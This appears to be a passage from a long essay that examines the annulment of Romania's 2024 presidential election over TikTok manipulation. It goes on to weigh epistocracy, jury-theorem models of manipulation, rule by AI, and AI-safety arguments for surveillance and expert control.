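| November 2024 | 12 | Promoted another independent, Mircea Geoană |
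| December 2024 | 27,217 | Promoted Simion's party, AUR, and Georgescu |
| December 2024 | 4,453 | Promoted AUR and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu, from Turkey |
| December 2024 | 68 | Targeted Romanians abroad, from Moldova |

Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun and is now president, treats the network of 27,217 accounts as confirmation of the notes. The notes give a similar number, but they may refer to different accounts. TikTok traced the network to a company selling fake engagement, which anyone could have hired. The month in which TikTok detected the accounts also does not show when they were active.

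The network had only 70,800 followers, or fewer than three per account, according to VSquare, so its own posts probably reached very few people. It worked by posting large numbers of comments, which could have led TikTok's algorithm to show Georgescu's videos to more real people. Only someone with TikTok's internal data could estimate how many more, and even then it would be hard to say how many of them changed their vote as a result.

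The best evidence against the notes comes from a partisan source, the US House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican majority opposes European rules on platforms. The committee's February 2026 report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II*, drew on documents it had subpoenaed from technology companies. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, the documents show TikTok telling the Romanian authorities and the European Commission that it had seen no evidence, either in its own checks or from others, that 25,000 accounts were acting together.

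That statement deserves weight, because the Romanian authorities should have been able to give TikTok a list of the accounts. But Ernst's *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections* (2026) reports that the committee's staff concluded from such documents that the EU had interfered in the election and Russia had not. A company's failure to find one network cannot establish either claim. Spotmedia's *Romania Not the Focus of US Judiciary Committee Report* contrasts the statement with TikTok's later report to the Commission about the networks it had removed.

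TikTok had reason to play down anything it had missed, because the Commission opened an investigation in December 2024 into whether the company had done enough to protect the Romanian election. Its admission that it removed 27,217 fake accounts is therefore more persuasive than its earlier denials. There is good evidence that someone organised fake support for Georgescu, weaker evidence that this was the operation described in the notes, and no public proof that Russia directed it.

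### Who paid

The notes named a Romanian TikTok user, Bogdan Peșchir. The Brussels Times' *ECHR rejects appeal against Romanian presidential election annulment* puts his alleged payments to users who promoted Georgescu at $381,000 between 24 October and 24 November 2024. If the figure is right, someone spent that money on a campaign that officially cost nothing. The figure does not show that Georgescu knew about the payments or that the money came from abroad.

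In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payment for one of the influencer campaigns in the intelligence notes to the National Liberal Party, which was then in government. The party said it had paid for general messages about responsible voting and had not meant to help Georgescu. The intelligence agencies had compared this campaign to a Russian operation in Ukraine. A hearing with a few days to check payments might have uncovered the mistake before the judges relied on the notes.

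### The Venice Commission's standards

In January 2025 the Venice Commission set out when a court may annul an election. It did not judge the Romanian decision, but several of its standards are hard to reconcile with how the judges reached that decision.

It advised that courts should annul elections on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and only if the law clearly gives them that power. The Romanian judges relied on a general clause that requires them to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. They did not mention a detailed article in Romanian law on annulling presidential elections at a competitor's request.

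The Commission also said that affected candidates should be able to present evidence and arguments. In his complaint to Strasbourg, Georgescu said he had no opportunity to refute the accusations. The Commission also said that a court should identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and should not rely only on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. Iohannis had declassified the notes, so the judges technically met this standard, but the public could read the agencies' conclusions without seeing most of the evidence for them. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, argues that the annulment violated several of these standards and that the judges should review it.

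The Commission was more lenient about proof that the violations affected the result. A court must show that irregularities raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, but need not prove that they changed it. Austria's Constitutional Court could meet this test with numbers in 2016, when it annulled a presidential run-off over mishandled postal votes. The irregularities affected about 78,000 votes, and the winner's lead was about 31,000. Nobody can count the votes changed by an unlabelled video, so the Commission said that judges must explain their reasoning especially clearly in such cases.

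The Romanian judges gave no estimate of the illegal promotion's effect on the vote, although they could have made a case from the results. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, so if the promotion brought him roughly one in six of his votes, he would have missed the run-off without it. Lasconi beat Ciolacu, the prime minister, to second place by only 2,740 votes, so the promotion would have kept him out of the run-off if it had drawn even 3,000 votes from him and none from her. But this argument is too broad, because with such a small gap almost any breach of the rules could have changed who qualified.

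The Commission also warned against treating online success as suspicious in itself. A candidate can do well on social media without breaking any rule, and a court has to decide whether support from others violated the rules.

### The case in Strasbourg

Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights on 16 December 2024. Three judges unanimously declared the complaint inadmissible in a decision published on 6 March 2025. Some defenders of the annulment have treated the decision as an endorsement.

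The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's case on narrow grounds. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free elections only for "the choice of the legislature", and Romania's president cannot make laws or propose them to parliament. The right to a fair hearing did not apply either, because it covers civil disputes and criminal charges, and the right to stand for office is a political right. Georgescu also complained about his freedom of expression and association, but his lawyer gave no arguments to support this. The court's *Q&A* (2025) makes clear that the judges assessed neither the fairness of the election nor the annulment.

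The decision left a gap in protection, because the European Court of Human Rights could have examined whether the Romanian judges acted arbitrarily if they had annulled a parliamentary election instead of a presidential one. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers presidential elections too, but its expert committee can only issue views, usually years later.

### Georgescu's exclusion and the rerun

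In March 2025 the electoral bureau refused to register Georgescu for the new election, and the Constitutional Court rejected his appeal two days later. The bureau argued that someone whose conduct had led to an annulment could not meet the requirements for the office. Excluding him on this ground is close to militant democracy, but Germany's version requires a full trial before its highest court. The Romanian bureau relied on an annulment that the judges had issued without hearing Georgescu.

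No court had convicted Georgescu of anything. The Venice Commission noted in January 2025 that most of its member states do not bar a candidate from a repeat election because of the violations that led to it, although a criminal conviction can make someone ineligible. In September 2025 prosecutors indicted Georgescu over an alleged plan to overthrow the constitutional order after the annulment, which he denies. Even a conviction could not justify the annulment, because the alleged plan came after it.

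Simion took over much of Georgescu's support and won 41% in the first round on 4 May 2025, compared with about 37% for the two men combined in November. The governing parties' candidate finished third, as Ciolacu had in November. Dan, then the independent mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion in the run-off on 18 May with 53.6%.

Manipulation continued during the rerun. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) found a pro-Russian network of at least 215 accounts that supported first Georgescu and then Simion. It spread the unfounded claim that Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, was interfering in Romania's elections. Annulling one election because of online influence gives later losing candidates a reason to ask for the same. Simion asked the Constitutional Court to annul the rerun too, alleging interference by Moldova and France, and the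 judges rejected his request.

### The dispute in 2026

On 23 November 2026 AUR presented a report of more than 420 pages on the annulment. *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor* (Cristescu, 2026) summarises the party's argument that several groups wanted to keep Georgescu out of power and used the accusation of Russian interference as a shared justification. According to AUR, the governing Social Democrats and Liberals wanted a second chance because neither had a candidate in the run-off, and the EU feared a difficult partner.

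AUR has an obvious interest in this account. Its leader lost the rerun, and TikTok named the party as a beneficiary of the two largest fake networks. But parts of the argument are true. Neither governing party had reached the run-off, and European Interest quotes Ciolacu praising the annulment as "the only correct solution". That suggests a motive, but it is not evidence that politicians influenced the judges, who had let the result stand four days earlier. Lasconi, who was due to face Georgescu in the run-off, also condemned the annulment, so the reaction is hard to describe as a simple split between his supporters and opponents.

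Four days after AUR's presentation, Dan told journalists in Brussels that the election "was not annulled because of Russian influence". According to Hodea (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*, he explained that two of the court's three reasons had been evident at the time and that the 27,000 TikTok accounts had later confirmed the third. When asked why the parliamentary election of 1 December 2024, a week after the annulled round, had been allowed to stand, he answered that nothing in it had been as exceptional as Georgescu's rise from 3% to almost 23%. But AUR, which the largest network had also promoted, won about 18% in that election, so the annulment did not cover everyone who may have benefited.

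Dan's remark caused confusion, and he published a clarification the same day, reproduced in Cotidianul's *Nicușor Dan aduce clarificări privind interferența Rusiei în alegerile din 2024* (2026). He said he had been speaking only about the legal basis for the annulment. The judges had not referred to Russian influence, he said, and their ruling did not depend on whether a state was behind the campaign. He still believed that Russia had tried to manipulate the election as part of a decade of hostile activity, and he cited evidence the prosecutor general presented in 2025.

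He was right about the law, but many people had supported the annulment because they believed it had stopped a Russian operation. The notes that prompted the annulment also came partly from the foreign intelligence service. The former judge Cristi Danileț accused Dan of deepening the confusion, according to *Cristi Danileț îl critică pe Nicușor Dan după declarațiile despre alegerile prezidențiale* (Tescan, 2026).

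Dan has promised a full report since he took office in May 2025 but had not published it by 27 November 2026. On 3 December he said it would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). Prosecutors opened a criminal file on the annulment itself in July 2026, after receiving 600 complaints (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). The file concerns the events and names no suspect, so it is not evidence that anyone committed a crime.

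### The annulment against the five conditions

The judges only partly met the condition on the size of the harm. There is good evidence of unlabelled promotion and undeclared money, and TikTok's later disclosures support the claim about fake accounts. But the judges did not show how much any of this affected the election, and they annulled it before TikTok had disclosed the largest network. Russia's role cannot be judged until Dan publishes his evidence or prosecutors prove their case in court.

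The annulment more clearly addressed the harm than an internet shutdown would have, because it cancelled the result that the hidden promotion might have affected. It also gave the government time to tighten the rules on online political advertising before the rerun. But it did not stop the fake accounts, and it cancelled the votes of more than seven million people who had not voted for Georgescu.

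The annulment did not meet the condition that no milder measure would be enough, at least on the reasons the judges gave. Officials could have published the evidence and let voters decide in the run-off, as voters did in the rerun despite continuing manipulation. The judges could also have tried to postpone the run-off by a few weeks to hear the candidates and trace the money. Postponement would have stretched their powers, but less than annulment did.

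The judges' defenders can point out that the run-off was two days away, and that a Romanian president serves five years and commands the armed forces. If Georgescu had won and proof of illegal funding had emerged later, the judges would have had to remove a sitting president or leave him in office. This is a strong argument for postponing the run-off, since a short delay would have prevented that outcome. To justify annulment, the judges would have had to explain why a delay was impossible or not enough.

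The case fails most clearly on the independence of the decision and the right to appeal. The judges did not stand to gain, but Iohannis released the notes and then stayed in office until he resigned in February 2025. The governing parties also got a second chance at the presidency, though they lost again. The decision was final, and the European Court of Human Rights had no power to review it.

Romanians elected a president a little over five months after the annulment, which is slow for a repeat election but far better than an open-ended restriction. The bureau's reasoning for excluding Georgescu, however, has no time limit and could apply again at the next presidential election, due in 2030.

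The annulment's effect on trust is still unclear. Turnout was 52.6% in the annulled round, 53.2% in the first round of the rerun and 64.7% in the final run-off, so the annulment did not lead to mass abstention. But people may also vote in large numbers because they are angry or afraid, so high turnout does not show that they trust the count. A better test would compare surveys from before and after the annulment, with separate results for the two million people who had voted for Georgescu.

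## Whether expert rule would resist manipulation better

Romania's judges cancelled an election partly because they thought disinformation had misled the voters. Anyone who reasons this way also has to show that someone else would judge better, even under attack, because people who can mislead an electorate will target whoever decides in its place.

Philosophers who defend epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge, have made the most developed case for handing decisions to better judges. They were mostly concerned with ignorant voters rather than deceived ones, so how well their proposals would withstand deliberate manipulation is a separate question.

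### From Mill's extra votes to Brennan's exam

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill defended a literacy test and proposed giving better-educated citizens more than one vote. He expected that nearly every adult would eventually be able to vote and that most voters would then be manual labourers. He feared that they would know too little about politics and would pass laws to benefit their own class. Many scholars think he meant the extra votes to be temporary, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that he wanted them permanently. British graduates had a second vote, for separate university seats in parliament, until a 1948 law abolished it.

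Mill wanted everyone to have at least one vote, but the American philosopher Jason Brennan does not. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines a criminal jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that none of them has any right to send the defendant to prison. He generalises this into a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or seriously change their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people.

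Governments make such decisions all the time, and voters choose governments. Brennan argues that a vote is therefore a small share of power over other people, and that nobody has a basic right to such power. The principle applies to each decision separately. A man whose jury slept through his trial can still complain, even if the same jury did well in every other case.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan describes several ways to put the idea into practice, some of which other philosophers had proposed. A Cato Institute review of the book suggests that the civics test immigrants take to become US citizens could serve as the exam for a "license to vote." The table adds the point at which someone could try to corrupt each scheme.

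| Scheme | How it works | Where an attacker would aim |
|---|---|---|
| Voter exam | Only people who pass a test of basic political knowledge may vote | The questions |
| Plural voting | Everyone may vote, but people who pass a test or hold a degree get extra votes | The list of qualifications |
| Expert veto | A council of people who have passed a much harder exam can block laws | The council's members |
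| Enfranchisement lottery | A random draw picks a few citizens, who study the issues before they vote | The study material |
| Simulated oracle | Officials use everyone's votes, backgrounds and test scores to estimate what a fully informed public would choose | The statistical model |

On the blog Page 99 Test (2016), Brennan calls the choice between democracy and epistocracy purely instrumental, meaning people should pick whichever produces better results. If so, a scheme that is easier to corrupt than an election has a serious fault even if its members know more.

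The jury is an awkward model for a voter exam. Courts draw jurors at random from the public, and lawyers remove those who seem biased about the case. Jurors then hear both sides test the evidence, which most voters never do. The competence principle also applies to experts. If Romania's judges failed to check the intelligence notes they relied on, the principle counts against their decision, however well qualified they were.

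Brennan has a good point about children. Every democracy keeps them from voting because it considers them incompetent, so every democracy already accepts some epistocracy. Hinze (2020), in *Rejuvenating Democracy*, takes this argument seriously and concludes that states should abolish the voting age. A less drastic answer is that an age limit excludes everyone for the same number of years, and officials cannot change anyone's age to help their party.

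### What makes the expert boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the American philosopher David Estlund agrees with Brennan that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know the better ones. But he denies that knowing the answer gives anyone the right to rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

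Estlund uses religion as an example in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If knowledge gave people the right to rule and Catholicism were true, Catholics would have that right, and everyone else would have to obey them without sharing their beliefs. Estlund thinks the argument for rule by economists is no better. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is still a more satisfactory claim than "because there are more of us".

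Estlund's case for democracy depends on more than numbers. He thinks a system of government needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, excluding crazy or vicious views. Among the systems that pass, he prefers the one most likely to reach good decisions. Democracy only has to do better than a coin toss and its acceptable rivals.

Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* rejects epistocracy because reasonable people can doubt any method of picking the wise. He imagines a state that gives literate citizens two votes each, after adjusting the group to match the population by race, class and gender. Someone could still reasonably suspect that the literate share some other, unmeasured trait that makes them worse rulers. Susceptibility to a particular kind of propaganda could be such a trait. For example, graduates who read the same newspapers and follow the same colleagues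 online may all see the same false story.

Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. But once an exam has excluded some citizens from voting, the rest still rule them. Brennan also accepts Estlund's requirement and admits that an exam would probably violate it. For example, an exam would fail a woman who knows little about the candidates but sensibly follows the advice of a well-informed sister. He defends epistocracy as the lesser injustice, partly because he expects it to produce better decisions.

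*Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's authority can make up for other people's unreliability, but only if obeying the expert does not bring back very similar problems. If the public is easy to deceive and the experts are easy to deceive or bribe, the public gains little by obeying them.

### Why different mistakes help

The political theorist Hélène Landemore rejects Brennan's expectation about results. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) argues that a group's judgment depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able they are. If three situations are equally likely and each of three voters misjudges a different one, each voter is right two times in three, but the majority is always right. Three experts who all misjudge the same one case in ten would be right only 90% of the time, even by majority vote.

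Landemore thinks the simplest way to make a group's mistakes differ is to include more people, because selecting for ability tends to pick people with similar training. She draws on work by economist Lu Hong and social scientist Scott Page, including a theorem that diverse groups can solve problems better than able ones. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that the theorem's assumptions cannot hold when a group has only two options, as in most referendums. That weakens her account of deliberation, but the three-voter example doesn't depend on the theorem. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) also disputes extending Hong and Page's results to democracy in general.

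She concedes that when citizens share the same wrong belief, majority rule amplifies the error, and the group can do worse than one citizen picked at random. This concession matters most for manipulation because successful disinformation pushes many people into the same mistake.

### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how often a majority will be right. Suppose *n* people choose between two options, one of which is correct, and *n* is odd so that there are no ties. Each person is right with probability *p*. The probability that the majority is right is

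P = the sum, from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here *k* is the number of people who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from the group. With three people who are each right 60% of the time, exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one of them.

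The advantage grows with the number of people as long as *p* is above one half. A majority of 101 people who are each right 52% of the time is right about 66% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 such people is almost never wrong. But Condorcet's result depends on independence, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

The table compares 1,001 voters who are each right 52% of the time with 11 experts who are each right 65% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real electorate or council.

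| Situation | Voters' majority is right | Experts' majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 90% | 85% |
| Everyone becomes four points less accurate | 10% | 78% |
| An attacker controls three people, who always choose wrongly | 88% | 43% |

Without manipulation, the crowd is more accurate than the experts, although each expert is far better than each voter. Each expert would have to be right about 68% of the time for the experts to match the crowd. A shared shift hurts the voters much more because each starts at only 52%, and if they fall to 48%, the majority becomes reliably wrong. The experts start at 65%, so the same drop still leaves each of them right more often than not.

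Capturing individuals has the opposite effect. With three of the eleven experts captured, six of the other eight have to be right for the majority to be right, whereas with three of the 1,001 voters captured, 501 of the other 998 have to be, which is hardly different from before. An attacker would have to control about 39 voters to bring their majority down to an even chance. That is a smaller share of the group than three experts out of eleven, but far more people. In an electorate of ten million, the attacker would need about 385,000. A secret ballot also makes it hard to check that a bribed voter has done as promised, while a council's votes are often public.

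### When the mistakes are not independent

Voters watch the same news and hear the same speeches, so their errors are not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version of the theorem that allows for this. In that version, the shared evidence is sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading, and people judge independently given that evidence. Larger groups are still more accurate as long as the evidence helps more often than it misleads, but their accuracy no longer approaches 100 percent.

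Suppose each voter has a 52% chance of being right in four elections out of five, and a successful deception lowers this to 48% in the fifth. A majority of a million voters will then be right in practically every election except those with a successful deception, or 80% of the time. Adding voters cannot raise that figure. If the same deception lowers each expert's chance of being right from 65% to 61%, a majority of the experts will be right about 84% of the time. In this model, the experts do better than a large electorate only if such deceptions succeed in more than about one election in six.

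The experiments on AI persuasion give little reason to think that AI alone can do this at present. The largest shift in the earlier illustrative scenarios was 1.67 points, and it assumed persuasive conversations with half of all voters. That shift would leave these voters just above one half, but it would push voters who started at 51% below it. A president who lies on every channel may also move people further than any chatbot.

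Experts' mistakes are not independent either, because experts went to similar universities, read the same journals and defer to the same senior figures. In one model the encyclopedia mentions, the group has an opinion leader whom the others sometimes copy. If the other ten experts on a panel each copy the leader half the time and otherwise judge alone, the panel's accuracy falls from 85% to about 67%, even with no attacker. If an attacker captures only the leader, accuracy falls to about 7%.

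Voters face the same danger if many of them take advice from one AI assistant. If each voter followed the assistant's advice one time in ten, and that advice was wrong, their accuracy would fall to 46.8% and the majority of the 1,001 would be right only about 2% of the time.

### Whether experts are harder to fool

The 65% figure may make the experts look better than they are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and published the results in 2005. These experts were hardly more accurate in their own fields than specialists from other fields were, and simple statistical rules beat them. Forecasting is only part of governing, but a council that vetoes laws has to forecast their effects.

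Knowledge can also help people defend what they already believe. In an experiment that Dan Kahan and colleagues published in 2017, about 1,100 Americans had to interpret a table of figures. When the figures were about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same figures were about gun control, people who were good with numbers did much better if the right answer suited their politics, and this gap was smaller among people who were bad with numbers. A larger replication in 2021 did not find this pattern, so the evidence is weak.

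Critics of epistocracy often argue that knowledgeable people have vices of their own. Brennan answers in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection and that it otherwise relies on questionable empirical claims. The philosopher Adam Gibbons adds in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* that the same reasoning would count against democracy. He is right that everyone has vices, but the objection still applies to a scheme that concentrates power in one group, because that group's vices then go unopposed.

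Limited evidence suggests that knowledge partly protects people from AI persuasion. In the chatbot experiments, people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade, and early trials suggest that a short lesson about AI helps people resist. But those studies recruited ordinary members of the public, so they cannot show how a central banker would respond to a chatbot's arguments about interest rates.

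A 2023 study in medicine is a closer test of experts at work. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified about 82% correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong, compared with about 80% and 20% for the least experienced group. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists made many mistakes by following wrong suggestions. They had been given no reason to distrust the system, whereas a council that expects attacks might be more careful.

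Experts are also much easier to reach than voters, most of whom never talk to a campaign's chatbot. Someone who wants to influence eleven named experts can contact all of them, along with their assistants and the researchers whose papers they read.

Suppose a campaign makes everyone it reaches ten points less accurate on the day of the decision, and it reaches all the experts but only 5% of the voters. The experts' majority would then be right about 63% of the time and the voters' majority about 83%. This reverses the result in the table, where everyone shifted by the same amount. Ten points is roughly the shift in opinion that chatbots produced among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. Treating a change in opinion as a loss of accuracy is a simplification, though, and experts would probably move less.

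Experts have defences that voters lack, such as staff who can check where a recording came from. These help when a decision depends on spotting a forgery, but experts can often tell the public what they find instead of deciding for it.

### Who writes the exam

An attacker who can choose the experts does not need to deceive them. Gibbons, in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, calls this selection capture, in which a party in power writes an exam that its own supporters will pass. Capture would also undo one of epistocracy's likely benefits, since well-informed voters should be better at noticing when politicians serve a lobby.

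Gibbons thinks critics exaggerate the danger because opponents can challenge an unfair exam in court or teach their supporters the answers. He concedes that capture is a serious problem but argues that it is also an objection to many popular institutions. For years, neither lawsuits nor coaching stopped Louisiana's registrars, because the courts acted late and studying did not help an applicant the registrars meant to fail.

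His comparison with other institutions is fair, since parties also fight over constituency boundaries and judges' appointments. But a rigged exam would be harder to correct, because the citizens who fail it cannot vote out the people who set it. Citizens who lose out through a rigged boundary can still vote, and enough of them can sometimes remove the people who drew it.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

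Condorcet's formula assumes that political questions have correct answers. Some nearly do, such as whether a bridge will hold or which candidate took bribes. But in a presidential election, voters may be judging who would best serve the country or saying whom they want. The formula gives an answer only once somebody has decided which of these voters are doing, and a council of experts would have to decide that for everybody.

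The formula also assumes that everyone is trying to find the same right answer. But experts have their own interests, and a panel drawn from one class may judge accurately what benefits that class. Under universal suffrage, selfish votes at least favor different interests. John Dewey remarked that the wearer knows where the shoe pinches. Similarly, a poor tenant may know that her rent has doubled even if she knows nothing about monetary policy.

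The formula also leaves out accountability, because it covers a single decision, while politics involves a series of them. Voters can reverse a bad choice at the next election, and a politician who expects that election has reason to behave well. A model of this would need to include the chance of correcting an error as well as the chance of making one. Over thirty years, a body that is right 85% of the time but cannot be removed may do more harm than a removable one that is right 80% of the time.

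These omissions don't all favour voters. Voters cannot correct some errors, such as electing a government that then abolishes elections. Current voters can also sacrifice the interests of children and future generations, whom an independent body might protect. Most of the objections don't apply when experts decide only a narrow technical question and elected politicians set the goal and can change it. Even fewer apply to Walter Lippmann's expert bureaus, which would advise but not decide.

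### Rule by AI

If human experts are biased, easy to bribe and few in number, an AI system might seem better suited to rule. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, the philosopher Sean Donahue (2025) considers rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any human or group of humans. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to this kind of rule. Some of them might not apply because a machine belongs to no social class and does not work for money.

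Donahue still objects, because a people ruled this way would have no adequate chance to build a shared record of moral achievement. When Irish voters legalised same-sex marriage in a 2015 referendum, they did something together that they could be proud of. If an AI had issued the same law, couples would have gained the same right, but the public would have had no part in granting it. Individuals could still be kind or brave under AI rule, but Donahue's objection is about what people do collectively, and it holds even if the AI never makes a mistake.

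How much weight Donahue's objection deserves is open to dispute. A couple who had waited decades to marry might gladly have traded the nation's achievement for an earlier law. Nations also commit collective wrongs, often against minorities who had no say. The objection is therefore strongest when an AI would decide only slightly better than the public, and weakest when democratic mistakes would kill many people.

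It also grants that people could tell the AI was better. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a paper about using AI against misinformation, describes a circular problem that also applies here. Designers cannot know that a system's judgments are reliable without knowing which judgments are correct, and they cannot know that without a reliable method of judging. Following expert consensus does not solve the problem, because someone has to choose the experts. The paper proposes letting many human intermediaries, such as journalists and scientists, challenge both the machines and each other. Engineers can check a system's bridge designs by whether the bridges stand, but people disagree about what a good result in politics would be.

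An AI ruler would also be vulnerable to manipulation, because an attacker would need to corrupt only one system, by altering its training, its instructions or the information it receives. Its developer could make such changes without having to break in. Running a thousand copies would not provide a thousand independent votes, since the copies would make the same mistakes. In *The Rise of the Sophocrats*, the political philosopher Marina Calloni (2026) uses "sophocracy" to mean rule by those who control the systems through which a society gets its knowledge. Whoever could retrain an AI ruler would hold an especially direct form of that power.

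The philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2024) argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* that both the hope and the fear of AI rule are exaggerated, because machines handle political decisions badly. AI has improved a great deal since then, so relying on its limits as a safeguard is risky. Donahue's objection and the problem of capture do not depend on those limits.

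A government could instead use such a system as an adviser and publish its advice, as Congress does with the Congressional Budget Office. Voters and their representatives would get much of the benefit of its accuracy. If someone corrupted the system, its advice could mislead them, but they would still make the decisions.

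## AI-safety arguments for secrecy, emergency powers and expert control

Some people who work on AI safety have discussed monitoring whole populations, keeping research secret or leaving decisions to specialists, though hardly anyone in the field wants a machine to rule. Critics hear in these ideas the old claim that the public cannot be trusted with something new. But AI-safety researchers mostly worry about what a few people, companies or machines might do, whereas Roger L'Estrange worried about what ordinary readers would think.

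Four claims often run together in this debate, and different people make them.

1. Civilisation may survive some technologies only with much stronger policing and global governance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), presents this as a possibility.
2. A society that cannot tell reliable from false information cannot respond to a catastrophe. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, make this case.
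3. Some knowledge about dangerous capabilities should stay secret. Many AI companies accept this, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants secrecy to go much further.
4. Some decisions are too technical or too urgent for public debate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a version of this for risk regulation in general. In AI safety, few people state it as a principle, but critics see it in how the field works.

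### Surviving a black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering in 1933 that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and Bostrom thinks it was luck that these are very hard to produce.

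Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and the world cannot reliably solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years.

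Bostrom considers milder measures and finds that none works in every case. Deterrence fails against people who do not care whether the police catch them. Reducing the number of such people helps less than one might expect. He thinks they may be more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how many attackers a black ball would need, so he treats each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers covers only 0.3 of one such range, so it removes about 10% of the risk if the uncertainty spans three ranges and 5% if it spans six.

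That leaves policing that intercepts almost every attempt, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI flags suspicious activity for officers to review. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

He also suggests that after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a very accurate system. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains 100 plotters. A system that catches nearly all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter. To get down to a hundred for each plotter, it could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000, and constant monitoring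 could add new errors every day.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should feel confident that it is false. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that special interests could capture a world government and make political progress impossible. He offers a reason in favour of such measures that people should weigh against others, and makes no overall judgement. His practical suggestions start with closer tracking of laboratory materials and background checks on some laboratory staff.

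In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom writes that one superpower able to impose its will on everyone in an emergency would provide enough global governance to deal with the threats the hypothesis describes. He also argues that governments may need to build the surveillance system before a threat appears, because they might have only hours of warning. He admits that such a system would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that building one carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

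A worldwide surveillance state could be irreversible too, so the enormous stakes do not settle the question. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) also doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligent AI only in passing. A developer in that race may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. The dangerous actors in such a race are companies and states. Bostrom doubts that monitoring citizens would help with rivalries between states, and he thinks it could make conflict more likely. His argument therefore gives little reason to watch the public because of an AI race. It would give more reason if AI let any individual make a deadly virus at home.

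### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

The best-known attack on these ideas came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre that helped produce the work on epistemic security. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that the study of human extinction grew out of an unusual set of values. Its founders believed that technology should transform human beings, that total well-being is what matters, and that the distant future can outweigh the present. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of views that includes the second belief.

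Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that unrepresentative values can still be correct. People with almost any values would want to prevent extinction, so Cremer and Kemp's objection applies more strongly to the trade-offs. Someone who thinks that failing to colonise space would be a catastrophe will accept different risks from someone content with a modest future on Earth.

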